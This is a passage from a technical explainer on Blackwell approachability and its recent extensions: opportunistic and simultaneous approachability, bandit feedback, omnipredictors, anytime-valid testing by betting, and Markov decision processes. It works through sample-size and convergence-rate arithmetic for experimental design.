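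According to Principato and Stoltz, no earlier method was known to combine validity on every sequence with the standard length on exchangeable data. Zaffran and colleagues had shown in 2022 that ACI's intervals on exchangeable data exceed the standard length by an amount proportional to γ. In a March 2026 talk, Principato and Stoltz plotted the two methods' miss rates and interval lengths over 1,000 rounds of exchangeable data.

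BO-ACI converges slowly. Standard calibration methods have an error of order T^(−1/(n+2)) with n past errors. With n = 99, reducing this factor to 0.1 would take 10¹⁰¹ rounds. *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (Marinov, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) avoids calibration by using two online learners. One chooses a direction that separates the average payoff from a reference point in the target, and keeps it for a block of rounds. The other chooses the actions within the block to move the payoff back toward the target. Blackwell's strategy can't do this directly, because it needs a half-space that contains the target, and the target isn't known until Q is.

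After T rounds, the distance to the target is of order √d·T^(−1/4) with an efficient algorithm and d^(1/3)T^(−1/3) with a slower one, where d is the dimension of the experimenter's choices. For five arms (d = 4) and 10,000 rounds, these are about 0.2 and 0.07, ignoring constants. The guarantee assumes that every observed move lies in Q. A version that allows a fraction ε of the moves to fall outside Q adds an error of order (εd)^(1/3), which is about 0.16 for five arms if ε is 0.1%.

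Principato and Stoltz expect this work to improve their rate, but it doesn't apply directly because a single random outcome takes one definite value. Even exchangeable data therefore produce every extreme move, and the smallest Q containing all of these moves is the whole set. The work is better suited to frequencies from large batches.

The method suits the two-site experiment. The goal a ≥ 2b, to give site A at least twice its share of the cases, was unreachable because b might exceed 1/2. An experimenter can use the response a = min(2b, 1) without assuming anything about b. If b stays at or below 1/2, the average payoff approaches the target line a = 2b. Otherwise, it still approaches the triangle found earlier. Marinov and colleagues proved that the error falls like 1/√T when nature's moves have at most two dimensions, and here they have one.

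### Payoffs that the experimenter must pay to see

Blackwell's strategy uses the payoff from every round. *Online Learning via Offline Greedy Algorithms* (Niazadeh, Golrezaei and colleagues, 2021) studies decisions where much of that payoff is hidden. For example, an online shop that ranks its products sees whether visitors engage with that ranking, but not how they would have responded to another.

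Finding the best ranking is hard even with full information, but a greedy rule that fills one position at a time achieves at least half the best possible engagement. Niazadeh and colleagues run a separate approachability algorithm for each step of such a rule. At each position, the shop chooses a product and nature chooses how visitors behave. A natural payoff vector lists how much more engagement each alternative would have added than the chosen product. The target set is then the nonpositive orthant, which is approachable for the same reason as in regret matching.

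If the shop sees the full payoff, its regret against half of the best fixed ranking's engagement grows like √T. In the bandit version, the shop learns about a step's payoff only by using a round to explore, which gives an unbiased estimate. The regret then grows like T^(2/3).

This rate comes from balancing two errors. If the shop explores with probability p, exploring adds about pT to the total error over T rounds. To keep the estimate unbiased, the shop divides each observed payoff by p and records zero in the other rounds. The average squared length of the recorded payoffs is proportional to 1/p, so the total deviation in Blackwell's proof grows like √(T/p). The two errors balance at p = T^(−1/3), where both are of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the shop would explore 1% of the time, and the error per round would be about 0.01, compared with 0.001 under full information. Niazadeh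 and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for this type of game. In simulations of product ranking and of reserve prices in auctions, their algorithms did better than the benchmarks on average, and the full-information versions had less regret than the bandit versions.

In *Online learning and Blackwell approachability with partial monitoring*, Kwon and Perchet (2017) studied a more general problem in which the player sees only a random signal related to the outcome. The best possible convergence rate is T^(−1/2) if the signal doesn't depend on the player's action and T^(−1/3) in general.

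In most experiments, an arm that gets no samples reveals nothing. Whether this slows approachability depends on the payoff:

- For tracking, the payoff is the list of sample shares, which the experimenter always knows.
- In Vijayan's fixed-budget test, each coordinate weights an arm's divergence by its share of the batch. An arm with no samples contributes zero whatever its results would have been, so the experimenter sees the full payoff and needs no exploration.
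- If the payoff compares the chosen arm with the others, the experimenter has to estimate the missing results.

Even in the last case, a faster rate is sometimes possible. When only one arm's loss matters in a round and sampling that arm reveals it, standard bandit algorithms achieve regret of order √T. The T^(2/3) rate applies when learning requires a separate action that doesn't advance the main goal. An experimenter can therefore save many samples by first looking for a payoff that the planned samples already reveal.

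### Several target sets at once

An experimenter may have a separate target set for each hospital or group of participants, while every allocation affects them all. Hu and colleagues call this problem simultaneous approachability. Each of m goals has its own vector payoff and target set, and one sequence of actions must approach all the sets.

It isn't enough for each set to be approachable by itself. The counterexample, like the earlier one, has two shares that sum to one, but its limits are zero instead of 40%.

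Hu and colleagues give a sufficient condition. Take any half-space for each goal that contains its target set, and any weights on the goals. There must be one action that satisfies the weighted average of the half-space inequalities, whatever nature does. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. A separate online learner for each goal proposes a half-space.
2. The experimenter chooses an action that satisfies the weighted average of the inequalities.
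3. Goals whose inequalities the payoff violated get more weight in the next round, and the others get less.

With m goals, each goal's violation after T rounds is at most its own learner's regret per round plus L√(2 log m/T), where L bounds the size of a violation in one round. The second term comes from coordinating the goals. With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, it is 0.012 for 2 goals, 0.021 for 10 and 0.030 for 100, so adding goals raises the bound only slightly if they are compatible.

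Hu and colleagues use the method to make predictions that serve many users. Suppose a hospital predicts the probabilities of k possible diagnoses, and each clinic chooses treatments using its own weights for different mistakes. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that does almost as well for every clinic as the predictor in a comparison class that is best under that clinic's weights. A predictor is an omnipredictor if it is multiaccurate and also satisfies a form of calibration. Multiaccuracy means that the prediction errors are nearly uncorrelated with a chosen family of functions of the patients' features.

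Here the learner chooses the predicted probabilities and nature chooses the true diagnosis. Each of the two properties has a payoff vector proportional to the prediction error, and the target sets limit how far each average payoff can deviate from zero. If the learner knew the probabilities of the diagnoses, predicting them would make both expected payoffs zero. Since this one response serves both goals, the minimax theorem implies that the learner can also serve both with a random prediction made before seeing the diagnosis.

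For predictors based on linear functions of the features, the method needs about k(1/ε)^(k+1) examples to come within ε of the best comparison predictor. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.1 requires 30,000 examples with three diagnoses and 5 million with five. The best earlier multiclass result needed about (1/ε)^(4k+2) examples, or 10¹⁴ with three diagnoses, and covered only finite sets of comparison predictors. With two diagnoses, a specialised version of the method needs only about 1/ε² examples. Hu and colleagues note that some exponential growth in k is unavoidable for methods that rely on calibration and multiaccuracy. The paper contains no experiments.

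An experimenter with many goals can reuse the common response by checking whether each possible move of nature has an allocation that meets every goal. If so, all the goals are reachable together, and each can keep its own learner and its own units. The experimenter then never has to project onto the combined target set, which may be complicated.

### Evidence that allows stopping at any time

A test with a fixed budget controls the error only at the planned end. Checking an ordinary test after every sample and stopping at the first significant result makes false alarms much more common. Testing by betting avoids this. The experimenter starts with a wealth of 1 and bets part of it each round against the null hypothesis, the claim under test. If the null hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the experimenter can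 reject the hypothesis as soon as it does.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approachability Residuals to Anytime-Valid Evidence*, connects these bets to approachability. As in the earlier reduction from approachability to regret, an online learner chooses a direction uₜ in each round. If the payoff is rₜ, the residual is

qₜ = ⟨uₜ, rₜ⟩ − σ_S(uₜ),

which is positive if the payoff lies outside the target's half-space in that direction. Zhao shows that, for every sequence of payoffs,

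distance of the average payoff from S = average residual + regret/T.

In the earlier reduction, Blackwell's condition keeps every residual at or below zero. A test uses the same equation to infer the sign of the average residual from the average payoff and the learner's regret. If the average payoff stays away from S and the regret is small, the average residual must be positive, and the experimenter can win by betting on positive residuals.

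If no residual exceeds B in size, the experimenter multiplies the wealth by 1 + λₜqₜ/B, where a second online learner chooses the stake λₜ between 0 and 1/2. If the mean payoff is at distance δ from S, the wealth grows in the long run at least as fast as exp(δ²T/(4B²)), and the test eventually rejects with probability one.

Going without a rejection also limits how far the average payoff can be from S. With B = 1, a 5% error limit and a stake learner whose regret is at most log T, the distance after 10,000 rounds without a rejection is at most about 0.07 plus the direction learner's regret per round.

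Zhao also covers experiments in which the experimenter chooses what to sample. Suppose an old and a new sensor take paired measurements at several sources, and the null hypothesis is that the two sensors agree at every source. The experimenter chooses a source, and nature produces the measurements. The payoff has a separate coordinate, or block of coordinates, for each source, with half the observed difference for the sampled source and zeros elsewhere. The target is the origin. The coordinates are separate because a difference of +0.4 at one source and −0.4 at another would cancel in a single average.

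In general, the experimenter may choose only actions whose mean payoff satisfies the half-space condition under every version of the null hypothesis. In the sensor example, every source qualifies, because all the mean differences are zero if the hypothesis is true. The experimenter can therefore use all past data to choose sources in any way without raising the false-alarm rate, but Blackwell's condition then does not help the experimenter choose between them.

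The theorem's guarantee that the test will detect a difference assumes that the chosen samples keep the mean payoff away from the target. Zhao credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the proof strategy and a counterexample, but the paper doesn't set out a counterexample. A simple one for the sampling rule is a case where the sensors disagree only at source B and the experimenter samples only source A. False alarms remain rare, but the test has no power to detect the disagreement.

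Zhao requires the experimenter to keep giving some informative source at least a fixed share ρ of the samples. If the difference there has size Δ, the wealth grows at a rate of at least ρ²Δ²/16. With Δ = 0.4 and a 5% error limit, this suggests that the test needs about 300 rounds if every sample comes from that source, 1,200 if half do and 30,000 if a tenth do, ignoring the learners' regret. Forced exploration can guarantee a minimum share, but the theorem doesn't identify the best allocation. Hsu and Shekhar (2025) combine exploration with a preference for sources that look informative, and prove a bound on the expected stopping time.

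The squared share makes Zhao's bound pessimistic. An experimenter could instead split the initial wealth between two sources and bet on each separately. The wealth at the informative source would have to reach 40, which takes about 370 samples from it, or 740 rounds if half of all samples come from that source.

The same bets can monitor an allocation rule that draws arms at random, where bad luck can look like a fault. If Blackwell's condition holds, the residuals are zero or negative on average, so the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 during the experiment. Reaching 20 is therefore strong evidence of a fault, such as a site not following its instructions.

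### Decisions that change the state

In all these cases, the same game repeats every round, but in a Markov decision process each action also affects the next state, as when a treatment changes how a patient responds to later ones. Li, Peng and Zhu (2020), in *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, treat the policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) as the player's move and its long-run values as the payoff. They use approachability to derive a planning method and a learning method, and prove that both converge to the optimal solution. An experimenter would need an extension of this kind if sampling an arm changed its later results, because a fixed payoff function f(w, v) would no longer describe every round.
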